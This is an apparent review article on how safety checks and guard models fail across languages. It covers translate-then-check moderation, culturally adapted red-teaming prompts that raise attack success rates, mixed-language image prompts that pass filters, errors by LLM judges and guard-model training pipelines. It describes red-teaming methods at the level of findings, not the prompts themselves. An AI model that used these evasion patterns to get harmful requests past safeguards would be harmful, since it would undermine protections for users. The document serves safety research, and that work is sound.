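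The labelling instructions were in English even when the post was in Urdu, which is a reasonable way to build a direct check. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers in English, Spanish and Basque. Their judgments were more consistent across languages when the instructions stayed in English. The study covered grading in general rather than safety, but it suggests that a developer can write one policy in English and apply it to untranslated messages.

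Kara-Isitt and colleagues report two measures. "Label instability" is the share of posts whose label changed between the original and the translation. "Missed-in-Urdu" is the share that the model labelled hate or offensive in English but normal in Urdu. Subtracting the second from the first gives the remaining changes:

| Model | Label changed | Flagged only in translation | Remaining changes |
|---|---|---|---|
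| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 6.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.6% | 9.9% | 21.7% |

The middle column shows that every model flagged some posts in English that it had passed in Urdu. This isn't enough to conclude that translating is safer, because the remaining changes include posts that the model flagged in Urdu and passed in English, where the harm was lost in translation. The study doesn't give the rate of these losses, which is the figure most needed here. The remaining changes also include posts that moved between "hate" and "offensive", which make no difference to a check that blocks both. For GPT-4o, the share of posts flagged only in Urdu could therefore be anything from zero to 15.6%. A chart of the label changes suggests that the two small open models, Llama and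 Qwen, lost more flags in translation than the other three, but it has no percentages.

The name "missed-in-Urdu" also suggests more than the researchers measured. They compared each model's two labels with each other, not with the labels people had given the posts. A post flagged only in English may be harmful, or the translation may have made it look harmful, as happened with the Palestinian builder's morning greeting. The percentages also aren't miss rates, because they are shares of all posts, including harmless ones.

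Small differences between the models deserve little weight. The study's statistical test found no difference between Claude's 3.6% and Llama's 6.5%, but a very strong one between GPT-4o's 2.4% and Claude's 3.6%. These results are hard to reconcile, since the second gap is smaller. The finding that the small open models changed their labels much more often than the others is more believable, because that difference is larger.

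If a model passed a harmful post in Urdu and then flagged its own accurate translation, its Urdu was good enough to translate the harm, but it didn't apply that ability when it labelled the original. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suspect that the script matters. Labels changed least often in the two of the five collections that used Latin letters, one of which was mixed with English. The overall rates may therefore understate the problem for posts in Urdu's usual Perso-Arabic script. This is only a suggestion, because there was just one Latin-letter collection with English mixed in and one without, and the mixed one had emotion labels instead of harm labels.

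### Changing the translator

Since each model translated its own input, one could suspect that this arrangement caused the changes. The researchers therefore took 125 posts and had two outside systems translate them: Google Translate and a small version of NLLB-200, the model from the *No Language Left Behind* project. They repeated the test on the three models that they could still reach; the companies hosting Llama and Qwen had withdrawn access. These are the shares of posts whose label changed:

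| Model | Its own translation | Google Translate | NLLB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 12.0% | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6% | 12.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.8% | 15.2% | 24.0% |

Google's results are close to those for the models' own translations, so the effect probably didn't come from having models judge their own translations. NLLB-200 produced many more changes, which the researchers attribute to its weaker Urdu. The sample is too small to say much about harm that a model flagged only in translation. GPT-4o did this for four posts with its own translation, three with Google's and seven with NLLB-200's.

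When two outside systems translated the same post, a model gave both translations the same label in only 76.8% to 86.4% of cases, depending on the model. Switching translators therefore changed about as many labels as switching from the Urdu original to an English translation. A developer can't assume that a result for one translate-then-check system holds for another with a different translator.

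The models are also no longer current. GPT-4o and the two small open models date from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025. Newer models may be more consistent, but the study didn't test any.

### Flags lost in both directions

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), a study of image prompts, does separate the two directions. People at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states wrote prompts that led image generators to produce harmful pictures. Many prompts mixed English with a local language. The researchers translated the non-English parts into English with Google Translate, then gave the original and translated prompts to ShieldGemma, a guard model, and Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity.

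| | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |
| Flagged only in English | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Flagged only in the mixed version | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Flagged in neither | 92.97% | 74.10% |

The paper emphasises the prompts that got through in mixed language. Of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged in English, 39% passed in the original mixed-language version, as did about 25% of those that Perspective API flagged in English. But 32% of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged in the original passed after translation (1.57 out of 4.90), as did 24% of those that Perspective API flagged in the original. On this evidence, translating gains only slightly more flags than it loses.

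Many of these flags could be wrong, because nobody labelled the wording of the prompts as harmful or harmless. The organisers had encouraged participants to write prompts that looked harmless but still produced harmful pictures. Two of the published examples depend on a single ordinary word rather than an idiom. A prompt about someone serving pork in a *masjid* was flagged only after the word was translated as "mosque". Another, about a man holding *igiya*, was flagged in the original but not after the word was translated as "rope", and the original flag looks like a false alarm. Rastogi and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that the two versions get different labels, but not that either label is more accurate.

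### What running both checks buys

If each check catches some messages that the other misses, a developer can run both and flag a message when either one objects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct check misses 30% of harmful messages and flags 5% of harmless ones, while the translated check misses 40% and flags 8%. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one tells you nothing about the other, then:

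harmful messages missed by both = 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%

harmless messages flagged by at least one = 1 − (0.95 × 0.92) = 12.6%

Using the two checks together lowers the miss rate from 30% to 12%, but the false alarm rate is more than twice that of the direct check alone. This can be a serious problem in practice because most messages are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, the direct check would catch 70 and raise 495 false alarms, while the two together would catch 88 and raise about 1,247. That is around 42 extra false alarms for each of the 18 additional catches.

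A developer could instead flag a message only when it fails both checks. With the same numbers, the false alarm rate would fall to 0.4%, but the pair would miss 58% of the harmful messages, far more than either check alone. This may suit a platform that deletes accounts automatically, but not one that is mainly trying to catch threats.

The 12% depends on independence, which is unlikely when some messages are harder than others for both checks. Suppose half the harmful messages are plain and half depend on an idiom. The direct check misses 10% of the plain ones and 50% of the idiomatic ones, and the translated check misses 10% and 70%. Their overall miss rates are still 30% and 40%, but the result of combining them changes:

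| How the errors are related | Plain messages missed by both | Idiomatic messages missed by both | All harmful messages missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent across all messages | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Independent among plain and among idiomatic messages | 1% | 35% | 18% |
| Same, but translation rescues no idiom that the direct check misses | 1% | 50% | 25.5% |

In the middle row, the combined miss rate rises to 18% only because idioms are hard for both checks, without any assumption that both miss the same particular idioms. In the last row, the second check barely helps with idioms, and almost all of its benefit comes from plain messages.

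There are good reasons to expect a result nearer the last row. The translator and the direct check were probably trained on much of the same web text, so both are likely to misread an idiom that is rare in it. If the direct check takes *casser sa pipe* literally and the translator writes "break his pipe", the English classifier repeats the mistake. Such shared mistakes are more likely when the same model translates and judges, as in the Urdu study. Neither check can recognise the visitor's remark about the shop as a threat without information about who he is.

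Kara-Isitt and colleagues may have found a blind spot that models share. All five models labelled 1,216 posts normal in the original language that human annotators had labelled hate. The researchers haven't reviewed these posts by hand, and the human label looks wrong for at least one, which defends a religious minority. They also don't report how many of the 1,216 posts the models labelled hate in translation, which would show directly whether also checking the translation helps.

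The image prompts also can't show whether the two checks make the same mistakes. ShieldGemma flagged both versions of 3.33% of prompts, compared with about 0.3% expected if its flags on the two versions were independent. Much of that overlap may be correct, since a harmful prompt should be flagged in both versions. Measuring shared mistakes requires reliably labeled messages and a count of the harmful ones that both checks miss.

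The two checks' false alarms can also overlap. If both flag the same harmless messages, because a word looks alarming in both the original and the translation, the combined false alarm rate could be as low as 8% instead of 12.6%. Combining two very similar checks adds little protection and few extra false alarms. Protection improves more when the checks draw on different knowledge, as with a local classifier trained on native posts and a translator that is good at idioms.

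The developer should also compare running both checks with making one check stricter. A check on the original text that is allowed to flag 12.6% of harmless messages instead of 5% will usually miss fewer than 30% of the harmful ones, and it needs no translator. The second check is worth adding only if the pair misses fewer harmful messages than the stricter single check at the same false alarm rate. To find out whether it helps with hidden meaning, the developer has to make that comparison on idiomatic messages alone.

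## How much of the failure comes from culture and idiom?

None of the studies below gives a figure for how much of the failure comes from idiom, but several measure what happens when test prompts use local names, institutions and scenarios instead of American ones. In one study this change raised the share of harmful answers by 9.3 percentage points on average, and in another it lowered a harm score by about 4 points. The effect depends on the model and on how the researchers wrote the prompts, and the automatic judges that label the answers also make errors.

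### Four explanations for the same result

A model that gives more harmful answers in Thai than in English may have learned too little Thai or had too little safety training in it. The test may be flawed, because a bad translation can turn a harmful request into a different one. The model may refuse too rarely in every language, including English. Or the request may involve something that means more or less to Thai speakers than to the people who wrote the test.

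Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Where one would expect failures |
|---|---|
| Weak language coverage | On most prompts in the language, especially if it has little training text |
| Bad test translations | On the mistranslated prompts |
| Generally weak model | In English too |
| Meaning tied to a culture | On particular prompts, even well-translated ones |

An average score for each language mixes all four. The Stanford study by Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them.

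### The item-response formula

The researchers used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts with translations into nine languages, from Chinese to Javanese. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them smaller or faster versions, at up to four randomness settings each, for a total of 61 configurations. They ran all 3,150 prompts ten times in each configuration, which produced about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and the researchers reduced the grades to safe or unsafe.

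They then applied item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats a pupil's chance of answering correctly as depending on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the pupil is a model, the question is a prompt, and a safe response counts as correct:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The other terms are:

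- θ, the model's general ability to respond safely;
- δ, how much that ability changes in this language compared with English;
- β, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English;
- γ, the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt, whichever model answers;
- τ, the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language, after allowing for everything else;
- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

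In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0. The chance of a safe response in English is then σ(2), or 88%. If δ is −0.2, γ is 0.3 and τ is 0 in Bengali, the chance falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If τ is 2 instead, it falls to σ(−0.5), or 38%.

A generally weak model has a low θ, and weak language coverage affects δ and γ. Bad translations and cultural meaning both affect τ, so the formula alone can't separate their effects.

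The method also can't fully separate γ from τ without an extra assumption. Raising a language's γ by 1 and lowering every τ in that language by 1 would leave the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. For the other prompts, the method favours τ values near zero unless the data clearly support other values. A cultural difference that affected nearly every prompt in a language would therefore count as γ, and a reader looking for culture only in τ would miss it.

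### What the estimates say about language and translation

The English results are evidence against weak language coverage as the main cause, because models should then be safest in English. Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave their largest share of unsafe answers in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Many of these are the same model at different settings. When the researchers counted each model once, 6 of 16 did worst in English.

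For Grok, 22.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers found signs of incomprehension in only about 2% of its answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, so the lower Bengali rate probably doesn't come from Grok failing to understand the requests. This reversal of the usual pattern also appeared on another test set, XSafety, in 22 of 53 configurations, though partly in different models. The researchers have no explanation for it. GPT models often followed the usual pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

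Because the families differ in this way, language effects partly cancel out in the pooled results. Each language's average failure rate barely predicted individual answers, with an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. The full formula reached 0.94. Without τ, the term for prompt-specific gaps, it reached 0.89, so these gaps matter, but the formula predicts well without them.

Translation quality, as measured by automatic scores, explains only about 1% of the variation in τ (the correlation is about −0.10, which squares to 0.01). When native speakers rated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions, the correlation between their ratings and τ was −0.01.

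Bad translations still produced some of the largest gaps. Poorly translated prompts had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for well-translated ones. Six severe mistranslations were among the most extreme values, when about two would be expected by chance. Such errors barely affect the correlation because they are rare, but they can badly distort the result for a single prompt. If a mistranslation removes the harm from a request, the model may also give a harmless answer that a judge then labels unsafe because the original request was harmful.

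The prompt about hot-wiring a car is the biggest outlier, accounting for seven of the 15 highest values of τ, each in a different language. The Bengali version, with a τ of 8.2, is one of the six severe mistranslations. The Thai version isn't, but its τ is 7.9, so mistranslation may not be the whole explanation. Perhaps the English slang itself triggers refusals that a plain description in another language doesn't.

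This prompt also weakens one of the study's broader findings, that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes, above all theft. Among the 100 highest values of τ, the 18 for theft average 4.0. Without the seven from this prompt, the theft average falls to about 2.1, similar to the averages for bullying and discrimination.

### What is left for culture

The other 99% of the variation includes chance, errors by the judge and differences in wording that no quality score captures, so culture can't account for all of it. The ranking of prompts by τ also depends partly on the choice of English as the reference language. When the researchers refitted the formula with other reference languages, the lists of the 100 largest gaps overlapped much more than chance would produce, but they were far from identical.

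The most direct evidence on culture comes from 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme values of τ. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Some of these prompts mentioned things foreign to the target culture, such as the FBI or American Social Security numbers. In five of the 12, the speaker felt that the request had become less threatening or less specific, or had changed in formality.

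Those five come closest to the problem of intended meaning, but they are few. Without the same check on prompts with small gaps, it's also unclear whether 12 out of 30 is unusual. Zhang and colleagues call culture a plausible contributing factor but don't claim to have confirmed it.

### Why a translated test leaves out native idioms

Like translated training data, a test that began as a list of English requests is unlikely to contain native idioms, so the study can't show how a model handles a Bengali idiom for killing. For the same reason, it can't show how a model handles code words, local historical references or polite threats.

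The formula also can't be applied to a threat that exists only as a Bengali idiom, because β is a prompt's difficulty in English and τ is the departure from that difficulty. Someone could write an English paraphrase to supply β, but it would probably state the threat openly. The comparison would then mix the effect of the idiom with the effect of the language.

English safety tests contain little cultural material to adapt. Kim, An and colleagues (2026) built *KSAFE-MM*, a Korean test with images and text, from an English test. They found that only 8–10% of the English queries had any cultural element. The rest were general requests, which they simply translated.

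Some newer tests include prompts first written in languages other than English. LinguaSafe covers 12 languages with a mix of translated, adapted and native-authored prompts. Zhang and colleagues point out that only a fraction are native-authored, and that these have no matching versions in other languages. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues argue for native-authored tests of guard models and provide 21,640 human-verified samples in eight Southeast Asian languages.

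### Translated prompts against adapted ones

Choi, Lim and Kim (2026) give the clearest comparison of translation with cultural adaptation in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*. They made two versions of each of 500 English prompts in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. One was a direct translation, and the other kept the harmful aim but put it in a local setting drawn from news, law and online communities. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both versions, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

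The attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model answers harmfully, was higher for the adapted prompts than for the translated prompts in all 16 combinations of model and language. It averaged 35.7% for the translated prompts and 45.0% for the adapted prompts, a difference of 9.3 percentage points. The average increase was 11.8 points in Thai, 9.1 in Korean, 8.5 in Khmer and 7.9 in Japanese.

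The results for Korean and Khmer, which has far less training text, also show how much the language itself matters:

| Model | Korean, translated | Korean, adapted | Khmer, translated | Khmer, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0% | 51.8% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | 30.6% | 62.7% | 69.6% |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 25.4% | 35.8% | 68.2% | 70.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.6% | 34.4% | 15.6% | 34.2% |

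Switching from translated Korean prompts to translated Khmer ones raised Qwen's failure rate by about 40 points, while adapting the Khmer prompts raised it by 7. Gemma did no worse in Khmer than in Korean, but adapting the Khmer prompts more than doubled its failure rate in that language. Weak language coverage is therefore the larger problem for Qwen, and local content is the larger one for Gemma.

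The adapted prompts differ from the translations in plausibility as well as culture. GPT-4.1 scored every prompt for plausibility from 0 to 5, and the Japanese average rose from 2.84 to 4.37 with adaptation. A more believable request may get more help whatever its cultural setting. GPT-4.1 also scored cultural depth from 0 to 3. Thai gained the least depth (1.33 points) but had the largest rise in harmful answers. This suggests that depth may not explain the rise, but four languages are too few to settle the point.

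The effect also varied by harm category. Adaptation lowered the rate in four of the 48 combinations of language and category, with a drop of 15.5 points for Korean misinformation. The individual figures are rough because each combination has only about 42 prompts (500 prompts across 12 categories).

Choi and colleagues took their adaptation method from *CAGE*, in which Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) also argue that direct translation misses weaknesses rooted in local culture and law. The two papers share two authors, so they aren't independent confirmation. KSAFE-MM reports a smaller effect. For one model, Qwen3-VL 8B, cultural adaptation raised the attack success rate from 37.4% to 40.1%.

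### African languages and ten countries

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in seven African languages with translated prompts, culturally adapted prompts and new prompts written by people in Nigeria. Models refused the adapted prompts least often, but these usually contained more detail than the originals, so the researchers don't treat the two as equivalent. The Nigerian writers wrote their prompts in English for later translation, which makes the content local but leaves little room for idioms from the seven languages. The researchers also removed prompts from the Nigerian-written set that GPT-5.2 refused easily, so that set is harder by design.

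A refusal rate can be misleading as well. TukaBench has a separate label, "deflected", for answers that neither help nor refuse, often because the model seems not to have understood. The comparison between English and the African languages shows why this matters:

| Model | Harmful: English | Harmful: African | Refused: English | Refused: African | Deflected: English | Deflected: African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
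| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 56.3% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 23.5% | 79.0% | 60.7% | 4.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 21.9% | 44.0% |

GPT-3.5 refused far less often in the African languages, but it did not give harmful answers more often. Instead, it mostly failed to engage with the request. This confusion would look like a large loss of safety in a test that counted every answer other than a refusal as unsafe, and it would not show up at all in a test that counted only harmful answers.

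Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *XL-SafetyBench*. Across 27 local models, the attack success rate correlated at −0.81 with the rate of irrelevant or incoherent answers. Some of the models with the lowest attack success rates apparently scored that low because they gave such answers, rather than because they refused harmful requests.

XL-SafetyBench covers ten country-language pairs. Half of its harm subcategories are country-specific, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the large lump-sum deposit that many Korean tenants pay. Translating a general English prompt would not produce that scenario.

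The benchmark also contains 100 everyday requests per country with a cultural mistake hidden in the details. In France, for example, chrysanthemums signify death, so they make a poor thank-you present. A model passes only if it notices the mistake without being asked. Models that were good at resisting harmful requests were not always good at this, so refusing to help with local crimes and recognising local meanings seem to be partly separate skills.

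### Why Korean looked safer in another study

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) expected Korean content to weaken safeguards but found the opposite. Their benchmark has 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety. For 670 of them, native Korean speakers made a version for each combination of language (English or Korean) and setting (American or Korean), replacing American institutions and places with comparable Korean ones. The other 565 have no particular setting and vary only in language.

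For each task, three judge models answered up to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response contained specific harmful content. With y = 1 for yes, y = 0 for no, and a weight w from 1 to 3 for severity, the score is:

score = 100 × (sum of w × y) / (sum of w)

A safe refusal scores 0. Changing the prompts from English to Korean lowered the average score of 14 models by about 10 points, and changing the setting from American to Korean lowered it by about 4. With English prompts, all 14 models scored lower in the Korean setting.

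Much of the language effect seems to come from how the prompts were written. Red-teamers had refined them repeatedly against mainly American models, so translation may have spoiled wording tuned for English. When Lee and colleagues reduced the tasks to plain requests of one or two sentences, the average language effect shrank to 0.9 points. This second test measured how often models complied, while the first scored harm, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The closed models from large developers still complied an average of 4.5 points less in Korean, but the five open models from large developers complied 6 points more.

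Models also refused harmless Korean requests more often than English ones, in some cases about twice as often, so the lower scores may not mean better judgement.

The two Korean results conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues changed only the names and places in each task. Choi, Lim and Kim built new local scenarios around each harmful aim, and tested smaller open models. Believable local detail may help a request get past safety checks, while replacing an American agency with a Korean one doesn't. The results for the plain requests also fit the older finding that open models are less safe outside English.

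For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the language effect was 7 to 8 points smaller in the Korean setting than in the American one. A developer who tested these models only with translated American prompts would overestimate how much prompting in Korean reduces harmful answers to local requests.

None of these comparisons isolates idiom or indirect speech. They vary institutions, names, laws and scenarios, and a request for help with *jeonse* fraud can be explicit. The hidden cultural mistakes in XL-SafetyBench depend on unstated meaning, but the user isn't asking for anything harmful. The closest test of indirect harm comes from Sabadin and colleagues, who found that guard models performed close to chance on implicit-hate cases in Arabic and romanised Hindi, but those cases don't separate idiom from other indirect wording.

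### When the judge has the same blind spot

Most of these studies use a language model to judge the answers, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. If the judge doesn't know a code word, it may label a harmful answer safe. Let p be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then:

measured share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

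Suppose 30% of a model's answers are truly harmful in both English and Thai, and f, the share of harmless answers the judge wrongly flags, is 3%. If the judge catches 95% of the harmful answers in English and 70% in Thai, the measured shares are 30.6% and 23.1%. The model looks safer in Thai only because the judge misses more of the harmful answers. The judge might catch only 20% of harmful answers that depend on an idiom, and the measured share for that type of answer would then be 8.1%.

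If the judge's error rates are equal in both groups, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (s − f), so errors make the difference look smaller. A false difference appears when the judge is more accurate in one language, or on one kind of prompt, than another.

Researchers check judges by comparing them with people. They usually report simple agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when it is perfect:

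- For GPT-5.2 as used by Zhang and colleagues, agreement on 300 answers was 93% to 97%, with a kappa of 0.80 to 0.83.
- For XL-SafetyBench, agreement was 82.9% on 700 answers to harmful requests (kappa 0.66) and 87.6% on 350 answers to the everyday ones (0.75).
- For KSAFE-MM, agreement was 81.3% on 300 answers (0.63).

These averages can hide languages in which the judge does poorly. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 1,500 answers in six African languages, and found that the judge agreed with people less in languages with less training text and in less commonly supported scripts. Lee and colleagues found that the content matters too. The three judges that did best on the original English tasks had an F1 score of 0.88 on those tasks, but 0.75 on the Korean versions with a Korean setting. The researchers chose a different panel of judges, whose F1 score stayed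 between 0.78 and 0.86 on all versions.

The human check can have the same weakness as the judge. In the Stanford study, native speakers assessed the answers in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but evaluators relied on Google Translate for the other six non-English languages. The average kappa was about 0.75 in the three languages assessed by native speakers and 0.91 in the six translated ones. With only 30 answers per language, the difference may be chance, but we would also expect it if translation removed the nuances on which a native speaker and a judge disagree.

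Several judges can also agree and still be wrong, because they may all miss the same idiom. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 9,450 answers. The three disagreed on 17.7% of the answers to the 100 prompts with the most extreme values of τ, compared with 9.8% of the rest. A reviewer can use disagreement to find doubtful cases, but not to find a meaning that all three judges missed.

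### Gaps that chance produces

Developers and regulators often compare a system's best language with its worst. That gap is usually too large, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and a tester uses 100 cases per language. Each measured rate has a standard error of:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 3 percentage points

Some languages will score above 10% and others below it by chance. With ten independent results, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is about 3.08 standard errors, or 9.2 points. The tester would find a "worst language" even though the system performs equally well in all ten.

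Sabadin and colleagues simulated this for different test sizes. These are the gaps, in percentage points, that chance alone produces at a true error rate of 10%:

| Languages compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

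Testing more languages widens the gap, and halving it takes four times as many cases.

The bootstrap, a common way to estimate a margin of error, redraws cases at random from the data many times and recalculates the result each time. It works badly for the gap between highest and lowest. That gap can't be negative, so in the simulations the bootstrap's 95% intervals never included a true gap of zero. Redrawing also adds noise to a gap that noise has already widened. When the true gap was 10 points, the intervals included it only 64–76% of the time.

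Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the results among the languages instead. Shuffling removes any real difference between the languages, so the average gap over many shuffles is the gap expected by chance. A tester can then report how far the observed gap exceeds that average. If many cases come from one template, the tester should shuffle whole templates, because near-copies carry less information than separate cases.

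GPT-5.4's attack success rate in XL-SafetyBench ranges from 33.8% for Türkiye to 63.8% for the United Arab Emirates. Each country has 450 prompts based on 150 requests, so chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 7 to 13 points. The observed gap is 30 points, so it probably isn't due to chance. But each country has its own prompts, and the Emirati ones may simply be harder to refuse.

This inflation doesn't affect the average increase of 9.3 points from cultural adaptation, because that figure isn't a gap between best and worst. The ranking of the four languages is less secure. Their increases range from 7.9 to 11.8 points, a spread of 3.9, and chance alone would produce a spread of about 3 to 6 points if the prompts are treated as independent. The study is good evidence that adaptation raises the rate for these models, but not that it raises it more in Thai than in Japanese.

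If the error rate is 10% in most languages, a tester needs about 200 cases per language for an 80% chance of detecting one language with a 20% rate, and about 800 for one with a 15% rate. Each kind of case needs that many, so a test of harmful idioms in ten languages would need about 2,000 idiomatic prompts to find even the larger difference. HateCheck has about 140 implicit-hate cases per language.

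## What reduces the failure, and at what cost?

Besides running one check on the original and another on the translation, developers can improve a check's training data, have a model interpret each message before judging it, check answers as well as requests, and employ native speakers. Better training data has the most evidence behind it. It has reduced both missed harm and harmful answers in many languages. But most of that data began as explicit English requests, so the gains may not extend to idiom or indirect speech.

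### Adapting English examples

A team at NVIDIA turned an English safety collection into training data for a guard model in nine languages, as Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, describe. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model separates examples tied to a particular culture from general ones. A request for another joke about Jews counts as cultural, while a question about how to rob a house counts as general.
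2. A second model rewrites the cultural examples for the target culture, still in English. For India, the joke might become one about Sardars, a common name for Sikh men. Four models then label the new text, and the pipeline keeps it only if the majority agrees with the original label.
3. Google Translate puts the examples into the target language.
4. Filters remove bad translations. One of them translates the text back into English and discards the example if an English guard model labels this version differently from the original.

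The back-translation filter is badly suited to hidden meaning. Suppose an English threat that somebody will "kick the bucket" is correctly translated into French as *casser sa pipe*, then translated back literally as "break his pipe". The English guard model labels the back-translation harmless, so the filter discards a good French example.

Joshi and colleagues trained several versions of their guard model and compared their F1 scores for harmful text, on a scale of 0 to 100:

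| Training data | Average of eight tests | RTP-LX | PolyGuardPrompts (requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation without adaptation | 81.7 | 90.4 | 74.9 |
| With cultural adaptation | 82.8 | 89.9 | 78.9 |
| Adversarial examples added | 83.1 | 90.0 | 79.4 |
| Quality filters added | 84.2 | 91.5 | 79.3 |

Adaptation raised the average by 1.1 points, but it isn't clear how much of that comes from culture. The score fell by half a point on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts that people translated and annotated with culturally specific harm in mind. The largest gain was on PolyGuardPrompts, the test set of the PolyGuard project, whose model was also one of the four that labelled the adapted text. The pipeline may therefore have favoured examples whose labels fit that test. Translation itself made far more difference. An earlier guard model with the same base, trained on English alone, averaged 64.2.

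F1 combines misses and false alarms, so a developer can't tell from these scores how many more harmless messages the guard would block. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their method adapts ideas and social references rather than language. They instruct the rewriting model to change idioms, names and festivals, but it works in English and can't supply a Thai idiom. GPT-4o rated the quality of the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average, and some texts came back unchanged.

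Covering many languages takes relatively few training languages. When Joshi and colleagues went from two training languages to four, the average score for requests in 17 languages rose from 79.1 to 84.3. Going from four to twelve added only one more point. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a small guard model on 13 languages to serve 100. They sorted the languages into eight groups by how similarly an existing encoder represents them, then trained on one or two well-resourced languages from each group.

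This kind of transfer is plausible for explicit requests, because a request for a bomb recipe has much the same content in Spanish and Galician. It is less plausible for idioms. French isn't among the 13 training languages, so the guard could recognize *casser sa pipe* only through the encoder's general training. Bansal and Mishra used machine translation for the training data and their six main non-English tests, so neither is likely to contain native idioms.

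### Balancing harmful and harmless text

Translated training data can also create false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes an early guard model whose developers translated only the harmful examples. The model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty.

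The developers solved this by translating examples in pairs, matching each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic that uses much the same vocabulary. For instance, a request about committing arson might be paired with a question about how investigators detect an accelerant. The model then can't separate the two by language or by alarming words, and has to learn something about intent. The final collection has about 1.26 million examples in 46 languages.

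One category of harmless text consists of figurative expressions such as "kill it in the market". These examples should reduce false alarms on idioms that sound violent, but they start in English, so they won't necessarily teach a guard model that Spanish *matar el gusanillo*, literally "to kill the little worm", means to have a snack. The category also doesn't cover idioms that sound harmless but mean something violent.

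The right balance proved hard to keep. When the number of translations grew without limits, harmless translations came to make up 65.6% of the collection, and the guard model caught less harm on English tests. The developers then capped them. The report describes the final balance in each language as roughly one harmful example to one harmless one, but its own breakdown doesn't fit that description:

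| Language group | Share of examples that are harmful |
|---|---|
| English | 45.4% |
| African languages with little training text | 36.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% |
| Indian and Nepali | 28.7% |
| Arabic script | 27.7% |
| European, Turkish and Hebrew | 26.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% |

A model trained on this mix could learn that a Chinese message is less likely to be harmful than an English one, the reverse of the weather mistake. The report's main results come from seven mainly English tests, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

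Automatic quality control also worked worst in the languages where the developers most needed it. They used a language model to check that translations of harmful requests were still harmful. In an Amharic trial, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review had found accurate. The developers turned this check off for languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, leaving only filters for refusals and garbled repetition. An earlier refusal filter had looked for English phrases, so it let a Swahili refusal into the data as a harmless example.

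On the seven tests, the smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0* missed 9.5% of harmful requests and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Those are good scores for a guard model of its size. But if 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a system with these error rates will catch about 90 of them and raise about 426 false alarms. The larger version missed 7.7%. The report gives its false alarm rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another.

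### Replacing the harmful words

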